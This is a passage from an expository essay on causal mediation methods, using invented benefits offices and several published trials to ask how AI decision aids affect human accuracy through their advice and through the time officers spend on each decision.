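In their reply, Imai and colleagues argued that scientists want to understand how the world works as well as how to change it. They gave the example that, to learn why employers reject black applicants, researchers must separate the effect of race itself from the effect of perceived qualifications, and a controlled effect at one fixed level of qualifications does not do this. They added that other accepted methods also rest on untestable assumptions, and that rejecting every study that relies on such assumptions would leave medicine and social science with few valid studies.

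Didelez's objection is hard to answer for a benefits office whose managers control the pace. The four averages in Office C's table are all controlled quantities, and they are enough to decide whether to keep the tool and whether to restore the hour. Natural effects become useful when officers choose how long to spend on each claim and managers do not intend to interfere.

Rubin and Mealli preferred a different approach, principal stratification. It sorts claims by M(0) and M(1), their handling times without and with the tool. If a claim would take the same time either way, any effect of the tool on it must come from something other than a change in handling time. Mealli proposed comparing these claims with those whose handling time changes. A much larger effect on the second group would suggest, but not prove, that time matters.

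This avoids Y(0, M(1)), but it relies on an equally unobservable group, the claims whose handling time would not change. Nobody can identify these claims because we observe only one of each claim's two handling times. Imai and colleagues defended their approach by arguing that both approaches depend on unobservable quantities.

A further difficulty is that handling time is continuous, so almost no claim would take exactly as long with the tool as without it. In the Office A example, the tool cuts 20 minutes from every claim, so none are unchanged. An analyst could sort claims into quick and slow, but a claim that fell from 110 minutes to 70 might then count as unchanged. Any claims that are unchanged may be unrepresentative, such as undisputed layoffs that take ten minutes with or without the tool. *Conditional separable effects* (2020) raises the same worry about medical trials and notes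 that estimating effects for such a group requires strong assumptions even under ideal randomisation.

For claims whose time does change, principal stratification defines neither a direct nor an indirect effect. James Robins, who defined the underlying quantity in 1986, criticised it himself, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015). One of his objections was that the effects cannot be added across successive comparisons when a treatment has more than two levels. If an office compares no tool with a basic version, and the basic version with a full one, the claims whose time stays the same may differ between the two comparisons. Adding the results would not give the effect of moving from no tool to the full one.

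Robins later worked with Thomas Richardson on an approach that splits the tool itself into components instead of splitting the effect of the finished tool. A tool that fills in forms and also recommends a ruling has two components, and an office could install either one alone. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* calls the resulting effects separable effects and explains that they need no cross-world assumption. Their meaning is also clear, which meets the demand in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) that researchers explain how anyone could carry out the intervention they describe. However, the components may not match the routes by which the tool affects decisions. Form-filling software may affect decisions only by saving time, but a recommendation can change both what officers believe and how long they read. An office that tested the recommendation alone would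 learn whether it was worth buying, but not how much of its effect came from the change in reading time.

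## Experiments that vary the suggestion

An office can change what its tool displays and keep everything else the same. If officers still have the same number of minutes for each claim, for instance because the next claim opens only after a fixed time, any change in their decisions must come from the new content, whether because they believe it or because it leads them to read different pages.

### Four changes to the screen

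A sham tool has the same panel, loading time and form-filling as the real one but shows nothing useful, perhaps only a general reminder of filing deadlines. The office randomly assigns officers to the sham or the real tool. Both groups know they are in a trial and have a new panel to open, so neither fact can explain a difference between them. With 60 minutes for every claim, Office A's officers would get 80% right with the sham and 88% with the real tool. But officers soon notice that the sham never helps, and once they stop opening it, it no longer imitates the real tool. The office should keep such a trial short and record how often officers open the panel.

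Another version shows the officer the dates, the earnings and the relevant provision, but no recommendation to grant or refuse. If this version raised Office A's accuracy from 80% to 85%, and the full tool raised it to 88%, the facts would account for 5 of the 8 points. The office might decide that the other 3 are not worth the risk of officers copying a wrong ruling. The split depends on which part is added first, as in Office C. A recommendation alone might have added 6 points, in which case the facts would add only 2 more.

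Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, used a similar comparison to study how Americans judge nominees to the Supreme Court. They analysed an experiment in which 1,650 people rated invented nominees whose profiles were randomly assigned to mention the nominee's party or leave it out. Among the 583 Democrats, those who saw no party were more likely to support a black nominee than a white one. Stating the party removed most of that preference, so the respondents had apparently treated race as a clue to party. An officer may similarly assume that a tool which advises refusal has found undeclared earnings. If the recommendation loses its influence once every officer can see the earnings, officers were using it as a clue to the facts.

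The office can also delay the recommendation until the officer has read the file and recorded a decision, which the officer may then change. Suppose 80 of 100 first decisions are right, and after seeing the recommendation officers correct 10 wrong ones and change 2 right ones to wrong, leaving 88 right. The trial shows both the corrections and the new errors, whereas a comparison between two groups shows only the net gain of 8. In the Douglas County child-protection transcripts, researchers could count only the changes of mind that officers voiced, but recording first decisions would also have shown the unspoken ones.

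This design needs a comparison group that takes a second look without a recommendation, because some officers would correct themselves anyway. Officers who know that a recommendation is coming may also read the file less carefully the first time. A delayed recommendation cannot anchor the first reading, so an office that plans to show recommendations at the start would not be testing the tool it intends to use.

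Finally, researchers can choose the suggestions themselves and decide how many are wrong. They can then see how decisions change as accuracy rises or falls, including at levels no existing tool has reached. An office could hardly give its officers deliberately wrong advice on real claims, so researchers use past or invented claims.

### Three arms in Office A

A manager who already has a tool can find out whether it helps, and whether the faster pace makes decisions worse, by randomly assigning claims to three groups. Officers decide the first group without the tool, the second with the tool at their own pace, and the third with the tool and a guaranteed 60 minutes per claim. Because assignment is random, officers cannot pick the easy claims as they did in Office D.

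| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (officers take 60 minutes) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Tool (officers take 40 minutes) | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Tool, 60 minutes guaranteed | 88% | 82% | 82% |
| Total effect | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Controlled direct effect at 60 minutes | +8 | +2 | +2 |
| Eliminated effect | −6 | 0 | 0 |

The controlled direct effect is the difference between the guaranteed-time group and the control group, whose claims already take 60 minutes. Subtracting it from the total effect gives what Acharya and colleagues call the eliminated effect, because fixing the mediator removes that part of the total. In Office A, the eliminated effect is 2 − 8 = −6.

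The control group cancels out of this subtraction, so the −6 is also the accuracy of officers who set their own pace minus that of officers with the guaranteed hour (82 − 88). An office that keeps the tool would gain 6 points of accuracy by guaranteeing the hour. If claims are independent, about 550 claims in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the total effect of 2 points would take about 6,000 in each group.

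The −6 does not measure how hurrying affects officers who have no tool. Offices B and C both have an eliminated effect of zero, but without the tool, the faster pace causes no loss in Office B and a 10-point loss in Office C. The manager would need a fourth group that works for 40 minutes without the tool to tell the two offices apart. The −6 is also not a share of the total effect, since it has the opposite sign and a larger magnitude.

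The eliminated effect is the sum of the natural indirect effect and an interaction, which arises when the tool's benefit depends on the minutes available. In Office A the interaction is zero because every claim in the control group already takes the 60 minutes that the guarantee provides. Suppose Office C instead fixed the time at 40 minutes, both with and without the tool. The controlled direct effect would be 82 − 70 = +12 and the eliminated effect 2 − 12 = −10. Losing 20 minutes does no harm to claims decided with the tool, so the whole −10 is interaction, which arises because the tool helps hurried officers by 10 points more than unhurried ones. In a real office, where handling times vary from claim to claim, the eliminated effect can contain both parts, and the three groups are not enough to separate them.

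The guarantee may also work only partly. Officers who are used to taking 40 minutes might use half of the extra 20. Office A's accuracy would then be about 85%, and the eliminated effect would shrink to −3. As Acharya and colleagues explain, a weak manipulation generally makes the estimate too small, so a result near zero could mean either that time does not matter or that officers did not use the extra time. To tell which, the office has to log the minutes they used.

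The design also assumes that the guarantee affects decisions only through the time officers spend. If officers take a guaranteed hour as a sign that managers care about accuracy, they may concentrate harder, and some of the 6 points would come from that concentration.

### A chatbot with a chosen error rate

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran an experiment in which they set the accuracy of the suggestions. They built a set of 770 multiple-choice questions about food stamps in California, covering mistakes common in official audits, and at least two experts confirmed each answer. Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers each answered 45 questions from a smaller pool of 89. They came from non-profit organisations that help people apply, so they advise claimants and do not decide claims.

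The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work unaided and 94 to see a chatbot's suggestion with every question. They collected right and wrong suggestions from language models in advance and chose how many of each aided caseworker's 45 suggestions would be wrong, from none to 21. They asked everyone not to use Google or other outside help.

| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' accuracy | Gain over control (points) |
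|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions (control) | 31 | 49% | – |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% | 8 |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% | 24 |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% | 27 |

Caseworkers would have scored 20 to 25% by guessing. The average gain across all chatbots was 21 points, but once the suggestions were about 80% right, further improvements helped much less. Caseworkers with the best suggestions could have scored nearly 100% by copying them, yet they averaged 76%. On hard questions they scored only 65% even when every suggestion was right.

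Gosciak and colleagues call this pattern the "AI underreliance plateau" and think it reflects a lack of trust. Caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one (the correlation between perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04), and they followed suggestions about as often whatever the quality. The exact shape of the plateau is uncertain because each of the ten accuracy levels had between 5 and 19 people.

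The researchers recorded the time per question but did not control it. The median was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without, so caseworkers did not gain accuracy by taking longer. They also had no file or manual to read, which left little room for differences in attention to affect the result. The 21-point gain in accuracy is therefore close to a pure effect of the suggestions, although caseworkers may still have read the suggestion instead of working through the question.

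The conditions that isolate the suggestion's effect also make the experiment unlike office work. These caseworkers could not check doubtful advice, as an officer with an hour and a rule book can. Wrong suggestions might do less harm in an office where staff have time to check them.

The suggestions in the experiment also appeared automatically, whereas a real chatbot helps only if the caseworker types a question and understands the reply. The chatbot that inspired the experiment, built by Nava, answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when the researchers removed the answer options. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, the chatbot's evaluation also included a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, in which use tended to decline unless organisations kept encouraging it. If fewer people use the tool each week, its effect on decisions will be smaller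 than the experiment measured, even if its answers stay equally good.

### Errors that follow wrong suggestions

If the content of a tool's suggestions affects decisions, officers should make more mistakes on the claims where the tool is wrong. Gosciak and colleagues could test this on 35 questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion and others saw a right one or none.

| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Right suggestion | Break-even accuracy of the tool |
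|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 30% | 85% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 22% | 79% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 13% | 68% | 17% |
| All (35) | 38% | 19% | 73% | 36% |

The last column follows from the others. It gives the share of suggestions that must be right for caseworkers to do as well as they would unaided:

break-even accuracy = (none − wrong) / (right − wrong)

To avoid lowering accuracy, a chatbot has to be right about four times in five on easy questions but only one time in six on hard ones, where unaided caseworkers are usually wrong as well. This calculation assumes that people react to a suggestion the same way however often the chatbot errs, which fits the finding that caseworkers followed good and bad chatbots about equally.

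The figures for easy questions come from only four questions. The researchers sorted questions by how well the control group had answered them, so a question that a few unaided caseworkers happened to get right could be classed as easy. This probably exaggerates both the harm on easy questions and the benefit on hard ones.

Mistakes that match the tool's are evidence that its suggestions influenced caseworkers, but counting them all overstates that influence. Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion got more than 80% of those questions wrong, while the control group, which saw no suggestions, got 62% of the same questions wrong. About three-quarters of the mistakes would therefore have happened anyway, because questions that are hard for a language model are often hard for people too. Without a control group, an office might attribute all of them to the tool.

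When officers can only grant or refuse a claim, an officer who errs where the tool erred must give the same wrong answer, whether or not the tool influenced them. With four or five options, researchers can at least check whether people chose the particular wrong answer that the tool suggested.

The attention route can produce the same pattern. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice on 100 claims, of which unaided officers would get 60 right. With the tool, they get 30 right when they have 40 minutes and 50 right when they are guaranteed an hour. The tool leads to 30 fewer correct decisions at the faster pace, and officers recover 20 of them when they have time to read the file. Removing the wrong advice but keeping the faster pace might recover fewer than 30, if unaided officers also need the hour.

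The content of a suggestion can matter without leaving the signature. An officer who has caught the tool in two mistakes may wrongly reject its next proposal, and that error falls on a claim where the tool was right. Omissions are also hard to match. If an interview summary leaves out an arrest, comparing the officer's statements with the summary's will not reveal a copied false statement.

### Risk scores at bail hearings

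A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested suggestions on real decisions. At the first hearing after an arrest, a judge either releases the person on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or demands cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about the person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) reports that half of all eligible defendants received an assessment for two and a half years.

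Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. The judge's decisions differed from the assessment's recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases where the judge did not receive the assessment. The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when given the assessment (standard error 2.0). But the overall share of wrong decisions did not change significantly, nor did the shares of unnecessary cash bail and of releases followed by a new crime.

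Wrong decisions were difficult to measure because nobody knows how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature bond. The researchers solved this with random assignment. Suppose that 750 of the 1,000 defendants in each group would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. If the judge releases 600 of those people without the assessment and 620 with it, unnecessary demands for cash fall from 150 to 130. Researchers can count the 600 and the 620 because those people were released and committed no new crime. They can estimate the reduction of 20 without knowing the 750, because random assignment makes that number about the same in both groups.

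The judge's decisions moved towards the tool's recommendations, and accuracy stayed about the same. Each decision had two options, so every switch towards the recommendation either corrected a mistake or created one, and the two must have roughly balanced. The recommendations were often harsher than the judge's decisions, and a court that followed them automatically would have demanded unnecessary cash bail from more people. The best rule the researchers found for choosing which cases should come with an assessment would have lowered the share of wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

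This null result comes from data that the researchers describe as interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial. They also report that the same judge decided with and without the assessment, so differences between judges cannot explain the result, but one person's habits may not carry over to others. For example, any tool would look useless if the judge routinely ignored formulas, and a decent tool could look harmful if the judge trusted them too much.

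A judge who sees scores in half the cases may learn how the formula weighs a criminal record and apply that knowledge in the other half. The two groups would then become more alike, and the trial would understate the tool's effect. To reduce such spillovers, the researchers kept only first-arrest cases, but a judge could still learn the formula from one defendant's case and apply it to another's.

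Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* describes several court commissioners using the scores, so the full trial may have involved more than one decision-maker. The final results were in the same direction as the interim ones. In *Abbreviated Summary of Final Report*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues found modest shifts in the commissioners' decisions towards the recommendations and no corresponding change in new crime. The council heard the results in January 2024, four years after the county began providing the assessment for every eligible defendant.

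*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, calls it the first field experiment of its kind. The trial randomised whether the judge received the scores and recommendation, so it measured their total effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues did not analyse how long the judge spent on each case. Like the Northampton County supervisors, the judge may have deferred to a high score or looked harder at the record because of it. Accuracy could have stayed the same because the assessment had little influence, or because useful scores were offset by less careful reading, as in Office A.

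More experimental groups could have separated some of these explanations. Because the assessment uses only nine facts, a clerk could have printed those facts without the scores for another randomly chosen group, to test whether the scores added anything to the record. In a further group, the judge could have written down a provisional decision before opening the assessment. Researchers could then have seen in which cases the judge changed the decision after seeing the score, and court staff could have timed how long the judge spent rereading the file before each change.

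## Experiments that vary the time

A two-by-two design randomly assigns whether an officer has the tool for a claim and, independently, whether the officer has 60 minutes or 40. This adds a fourth group, officers who work at the faster pace without the tool, which a manager needs to tell Office B from Office C.

### Four cells

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, 60 minutes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
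| No tool, 40 minutes | 74% | 80% | 70% |
| Tool, 60 minutes | 88% | 82% | 82% |
| Tool, 40 minutes | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Effect of the faster pace without the tool | −6 | 0 | −10 |
| Effect of the faster pace with the tool | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | +10 |

The interaction is the effect of the faster pace with the tool minus its effect without the tool:

interaction = [Y(1, 40) − Y(1, 60)] − [Y(0, 40) − Y(0, 60)]

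When the interaction is zero, as in Office A, the manager can decide about the tool and the pace separately.

The interaction is +10 in Office C, where the tool replaces the work of the last 20 minutes. Officers there should get the full hour back when the software is down and for claims it does not cover.

An interaction can also be negative. Suppose officers without the tool get 78% of cases right in 40 minutes and 80% in 60 minutes, while officers with it get 82% and 90%. The tool then adds 10 points at the slower pace but only 4 at the faster one, perhaps because officers need time to check its advice. A manager who bought it to speed officers up would lose 6 of the 10 points it could add to accuracy.

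The interaction also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a relative change. In Office A, hurrying adds 6 wrong decisions per 100 claims with or without the tool, but that is 30% more errors without it and 50% more with it. An office that cares how many people receive a wrong decision should use percentage points. It will also need a larger trial to measure the interaction than to measure the tool's effect, because random variation in all four cells affects the result.

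A flat time allowance can lower accuracy even in the slow cells, because some claims need more time than others. Suppose a quarter of Office A's claims are hard, and officers take 120 minutes on those and 40 on easy ones. They average 60 minutes, but a flat allowance of 60 would give easy claims time they don't need and halve the time for hard ones. If each minute lost per hard claim lowers accuracy on hard claims by 0.3 points, and the extra minutes on easy claims don't improve accuracy, the flat allowance would lower overall accuracy by 4.5 points. The office could instead allow the usual time for each type of claim in the slow cells and two-thirds of it in the fast ones.

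### The parallel design

A two-by-two trial shows what happens when managers set the pace. Imai and colleagues propose a parallel design, which runs that trial alongside an ordinary one, to estimate how much of the tool's effect passes through the time officers choose for themselves.

1. Chance sends each claim to a free-pace trial or a fixed-pace trial.
2. In the free-pace trial, chance decides only whether the officer has the tool. The difference in accuracy is the total effect.
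3. In the fixed-pace trial, chance decides both the tool and the minutes. The average difference between officers with and without the tool, at the same number of minutes, is the direct effect.
4. The total effect minus the direct effect is the indirect effect, the part that passes through time.

For Office A, the calculation is 2 − 8 = −6, which requires two assumptions. The consistency assumption is that an officer who chooses to spend 40 minutes on a claim would make the same decision if somebody else had set that time. The no-interaction assumption is that the effect of time on each claim is the same with and without the tool. Office C violates the no-interaction assumption, and comparing the four cells would show this.

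Comparing the cells reveals an interaction only if it shows up in the averages. Imai and colleagues construct an example in which it does not. In a casework version, officers with the tool must read the whole file to decide half of the claims correctly, while officers without it must skim. For the other half, the reverse is true. When officers choose how to read, they always choose the right way, so every decision is right and the total effect is zero. In the fixed-pace trial, half of the decisions are right in every cell, so the direct effect and the interaction both appear to be zero.

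The analyst would conclude that no effect passes through reading. But if officers with the tool read each file as they would have without it, they would get every claim wrong, so the true indirect effect is 100 points. Real offices are less extreme, but officers do adapt their reading to the claim. Running the design separately for different types of claim would catch the problem only if the types matched the difference in reading.

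Without the no-interaction assumption, the parallel design gives only a range for the indirect effect. The range is often wide, but unlike the range from a trial that randomises only the tool, it sometimes excludes zero.

### Nudging officers instead of forcing them

Consistency is most believable when people don't notice the manipulation. Imai and colleagues cite a brain experiment in which every participant wore the same magnetic device and did not know whether it was stimulating them. An officer will notice a 40-minute limit, but an encouragement design doesn't need one. The office randomly assigns officers to receive a message suggesting that they take more time, a message suggesting that they take less, or no message. Officers remain free to ignore the suggestion.

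Suppose Office A's officers with the tool receive a message before half of their claims, suggesting that they reread the disputed evidence. They take 20 minutes longer on half of the claims with a message and work as before on the rest. Average accuracy is 82% on claims without a message and 85% on claims with one. All of the 3-point gain comes from the claims on which officers slowed down, so the extra 20 minutes raise accuracy on those claims by 3 / 0.5 = 6 points. The design does not measure the effect of extra time for officers who never respond to messages.

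The calculation assumes that the message changes decisions only by changing how many minutes officers spend. A message about rereading the evidence could also make officers more alert during the minutes they would have spent anyway. If this alertness raised accuracy by 4 points, the office would estimate the effect of the extra time at 8 points when it is really 6. A message that mentioned only minutes would be safer, though it might still make officers concentrate harder, as the guaranteed hour might.

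The calculation also assumes monotonicity, meaning that nobody does the opposite of what the message asks. Suppose the message leads officers to spend 20 more minutes on 60% of claims, where accuracy rises by 3 points, but irritates officers into spending 20 minutes less on another 20%, where accuracy falls by 9 points. The gain and the loss cancel (0.6 × 3 = 0.2 × 9), and the office would wrongly conclude that time doesn't affect accuracy.

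### Crossover and yoked time

In a crossover design, the same claims go through both conditions.

1. Chance decides whether the officer first handles a claim with or without the tool. The officer works at a free pace and the office logs the minutes.
2. Later the officer handles the claim again in the opposite condition, with the number of minutes logged the first time.

This design produces the decisions that researchers can't observe in an ordinary trial. In Office C, officers who start with the tool get 82% right in 40 minutes, then 70% right without it in the same time. Officers who start without the tool get 80% right in 60 minutes, then 82% right with it in the same time. These four figures are enough to split Office C's total effect both ways.

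Instead of assuming no interaction, the design assumes no carry-over from the first round to the second. This would rarely hold in casework, since an officer who has read a claim with the provision highlighted will remember the provision. Imai and colleagues suggest a partial check, in which officers work at their own pace for some of the second round. If those who lose the tool do as well as those who never had it, carry-over is less likely. The check does not cover the effect of imposing a set number of minutes.

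If different officers handle the two rounds, those in the second round won't remember the file. Imai and colleagues propose a similar solution for a study of racial discrimination in hiring. Researchers would send a real applicant's résumé to one employer and the same résumé with a different name to another, randomly matched employer. This works because the assumption only has to hold on average.

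An office could do the same with time, using what psychologists call a yoked design. One officer decides a copy of a closed claim with the tool, working at their own pace. A second officer decides the same claim without the tool and gets exactly as much time as the first officer used. A third decides it without the tool at their own pace.

| Office C, same closed claims | Average minutes | Decisions right |
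|---|---|---|
| Tool, free pace | 40 | 82% |
| No tool, minutes copied from the officer with the tool | 40 | 70% |
| No tool, free pace | 60 | 80% |

Matching the time claim by claim is better than giving every claim 40 minutes. If an officer with the tool spends 15 minutes on a simple layoff and 90 on a disputed dismissal, the officer without it gets 15 and 90 minutes too. This keeps the link between each claim and the time it received, which assigning minutes at random would break.

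Officers differ in speed, however, and a slow officer may be given only as much time as a fast one took. Accuracy would then fall partly because of the pairing. The office can reduce this problem by pairing officers with similar normal speeds and having everyone spend some time in each role. It also has to use closed or invented claims, because a real claimant can receive only one decision.

### Sick aliens and a clock

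Researchers were studying automated aids under time pressure by 2008, judging by the references in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues ran an early experiment that crossed time pressure with different forms of AI advice. They reported it in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), which they published at a conference in 2024.

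Online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to each alien's symptoms. The best medicine scored 100, a correct but inferior one scored 50 and a wrong one scored 0. The AI's advice scored 70 on average. Some participants got no advice, some saw it with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving a first answer. Participants under time pressure saw a clock for the whole session and another that counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle. The second clock turned red when the time ran out, but participants could still answer.

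In the larger experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks throughout or without them.

| | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks | Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle, clocks | AI's faulty advice followed, no clocks | AI's faulty advice followed, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66 | 51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice shown with the puzzle | 77 | 74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
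| Advice shown after a first answer | 79 | 76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

The clocks lowered scores by 15 points among participants without AI, but by only 3 points among those who saw the advice with the puzzle. This interaction of +12 points resembles Office C. The standard errors of the four scores imply an error of about 7 points for the interaction, so it could be due to chance. Only about 20 people worked without AI in each time condition.

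The clocks also changed how participants used the advice. When the advice appeared with the puzzle and was wrong or second-best, participants gave the same answer as the AI 41% of the time without clocks and 59% with them. The average score can therefore barely change even when people copy more of the AI's mistakes. In a benefits office, those mistakes would harm claimants.

In the smaller experiment, a crossover in the time condition, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without clocks. Participants without AI scored 58 without clocks and 59 with them, so the 15-point loss did not appear. Those who began without clocks behaved differently in that first shift, but after one shift with clocks they kept working fast when the clocks disappeared. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people learned to do the task quickly and kept the habit, even if it reduced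 accuracy. Practice may explain some of the speed. Either way, once people had worked a shift with clocks, their shifts without clocks no longer fairly represented unhurried work.

The persistence also matters for Office A's remedy, because officers who get the full hour back after a year at 40 minutes may still take only 40.

### Experiments of 2025 and 2026

Time pressure also increased reliance on AI among specialists. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts made judgements with AI advice, both with and without time pressure. Their average score for how far their answers moved towards the advice rose from 0.48 without pressure to 0.54 with it, a gap that chance would produce about 2 times in 100. Because the same people worked in both conditions, they may have kept hurrying when the pressure was off, which would have made the measured gap too small.

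*Offloading Score* (2026) used tasks closer in length to office work. The researchers asked 40 people to build a web application with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. They wanted to validate a new measure of reliance, and treated it as established that people rely more on tools under time pressure. A higher score in the one-hour group would support the measure only if that premise is true, so the experiment does not independently test it. Because everyone could use AI, the experiment also cannot estimate the interaction between the time limit and access to AI.

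Time pressure doesn't always make people follow advice more. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered, saw the AI's advice and could then revise. Shortening the time before the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but shortening the time for revision usually reduced it, presumably because people kept their first answer. An office that varies only total minutes per claim would miss this difference.

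Researchers can learn about the role of time without setting it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports 816 decisions by emergency clinicians who received different types of AI support. The type of support affected the accuracy of their diagnoses but did not detectably affect how quickly they reached a first or a final decision. A change in total time is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy, though clinicians could have used the same amount of time to consider different information.

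### Habits that form during a trial

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people and found that only 51 dealt with the way behaviour changes as people keep using the tool. They define four effects that compare officers with different histories. The invented office might look like this in week 10:

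| Officer's history | Decisions right in week 10 |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 80% |
| Gets the tool for the first time in week 10 | 86% |
| Has had the tool since week 1 | 82% |
| Had the tool for nine weeks, then lost it | 77% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 6 points. The habituation effect is the difference between officers who are used to the tool and officers who are new to it, here −4. These add up to the global effect, here +2, which is what the office gets from permanent use. The skilling effect is the difference between officers who have just lost the tool and officers who never had it, here −3, which would suggest that officers have lost some of their skill.

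These effects do not explain why habits change. Accuracy may fall by 4 points because officers stop checking the advice, or because they grow tired of it and ignore it when it is right. Logged minutes would help distinguish these causes. If new users take 55 minutes and experienced users take 40, reduced checking is a plausible cause. An office could test this by randomising the minutes for experienced users.

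Wang and Baiocchi also show that randomising the tool claim by claim can bias the estimate of its benefit, because an officer who sees it on half of the claims forms only part of the habit that daily use would create. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time and constant exposure eventually makes officers 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, on top of the immediate effect. In one of their models, a long trial that shows the tool on half of the claims would then understate its benefit by 8 percentage points.

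The real error could be in the other direction. Swaroop and colleagues showed another group advice on only some puzzles. When there was no clock, this group followed faulty advice shown with the puzzle more often than people who got advice that way on every puzzle, perhaps because its scarcity made it seem more valuable.

Wang and Baiocchi's solution is a "stepped double wedge". Some officers always have the tool and some never do. The rest either start using it at different, randomly chosen times or lose it at different times, so every week includes officers from all four groups. Only this design can estimate habituation and skilling without further assumptions, but it estimates the global effect less precisely because fewer officers provide evidence for it. In their simulations of growing reliance on the tool, randomising by claim had the smaller total error until a trial had about 175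 decision-makers if the habit was strong, or more than 800 if it was half as strong. The British interview-summary pilot, by comparison, had 60 officers with the tool.

An office could stagger changes of pace in the same way. Some officers would keep the hour, some would work at 40 minutes throughout, and others would switch between the two at random dates. Comparing officers who have returned to the hour with those who always had it would show how long officers keep rushing after the time is restored.

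### A time cue in Peru

Peru's environmental enforcement agency, OEFA, randomised a cue about time separately from another change in the work. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) analyses 1,405 cases against firms suspected of breaking environmental rules. Ninety-five officers handled the cases between August and December 2023.

Managers chose the cases for 39 officers. The other 56 received lists from an algorithm that balanced workloads and accounted for legal deadlines. The algorithm also proposed completion dates, which were displayed on randomly selected cases. They appeared on 35% of the cases that managers assigned, all the cases of 34 officers with algorithmic lists, and half the cases of the other 22.

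Officers finished 40% of all cases by the end of the year. Automated assignment lowered the share by 5 points, and displaying a date raised it by about 4. Both results are significant only at the 10% level, and only after adjusting for case and officer characteristics. Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the drop to complex cases, which managers tended to give to experienced officers and the algorithm did not.

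If OEFA had introduced the lists and the dates as a single package and compared it with the old system, the two effects would have nearly cancelled, assuming they add. The agency might have concluded that the software made no difference. It randomised the dates separately, and so learned that it could keep the dates and return the choice of cases to managers.

The gain from the dates may not be a gain for the agency as a whole, because an officer who finishes a dated case first may leave an undated one unfinished. Ferreira and Cermeño León therefore looked at whether officers with more dated cases finished more cases in total. Such officers did when managers assigned the cases, but those managers chose who got the dated ones and may have favoured faster officers. Among officers with algorithmic lists, where chance set the share of dated cases, there was no clear gain. The dates also seemed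 to work mainly for cases that managers had assigned, with a gain of 5.3 points against 0.5 for the others, but that difference is well within the range of chance.

Neither treatment detectably changed fines or appeals. Firms appealed in about 31% of cases, and the estimates rule out a change of more than about 6 or 7 percentage points. The estimates for fines are much less precise, and automated assignment could have made fines anywhere from a quarter smaller to a half larger. Fines also exist only for cases that officers finished and that ended in a sanction, so the two groups may no longer be comparable. The researchers had also planned to count corrections to officers' legal analyses, a more direct measure of quality, but could not obtain the data.

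Neither treatment advised officers on what to decide, so the trial cannot separate the effect of a suggestion from the effect of the time spent considering it. But it shows that a working agency can randomise a time cue case by case while randomising something else officer by officer. A benefits office could use the same design with a decision tool in place of the algorithmic lists. Its time cue would need to be about minutes, because a completion date influences when an officer finishes a case but not necessarily how long the officer spends reading it. In Peru, the dates did not clearly change how many days finished cases took.

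### Forty imposed minutes

Every experiment that sets how long officers spend on a decision faces Rubin's objection that an officer stopped at 40 minutes may decide differently from one who finishes in that time. The stopped officer may have ten pages left to read, and even one who finishes may read worse when timed.

The alien experiment gives some support to this objection. The recommended time on the clock was 60 seconds per puzzle, but participants who worked without AI averaged 44, perhaps because of the second clock or a general sense of urgency. Their 15-point loss combines the effect of having less time with the effect of feeling hurried.

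A time limit doesn't always create a feeling of pressure. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015) on this point and describes models in which pressure depends on the time available compared with the time required. Under the same 40-minute limit, an officer with the tool might have five minutes to spare while an officer without it is 20 minutes short, so the two would be under different pressure. Who sets the limit may matter too. Ferreira and Cermeño León cite a 1986 study in which people doing complex tasks performed better when they had helped to set their completion targets than when they were given targets of similar difficulty.

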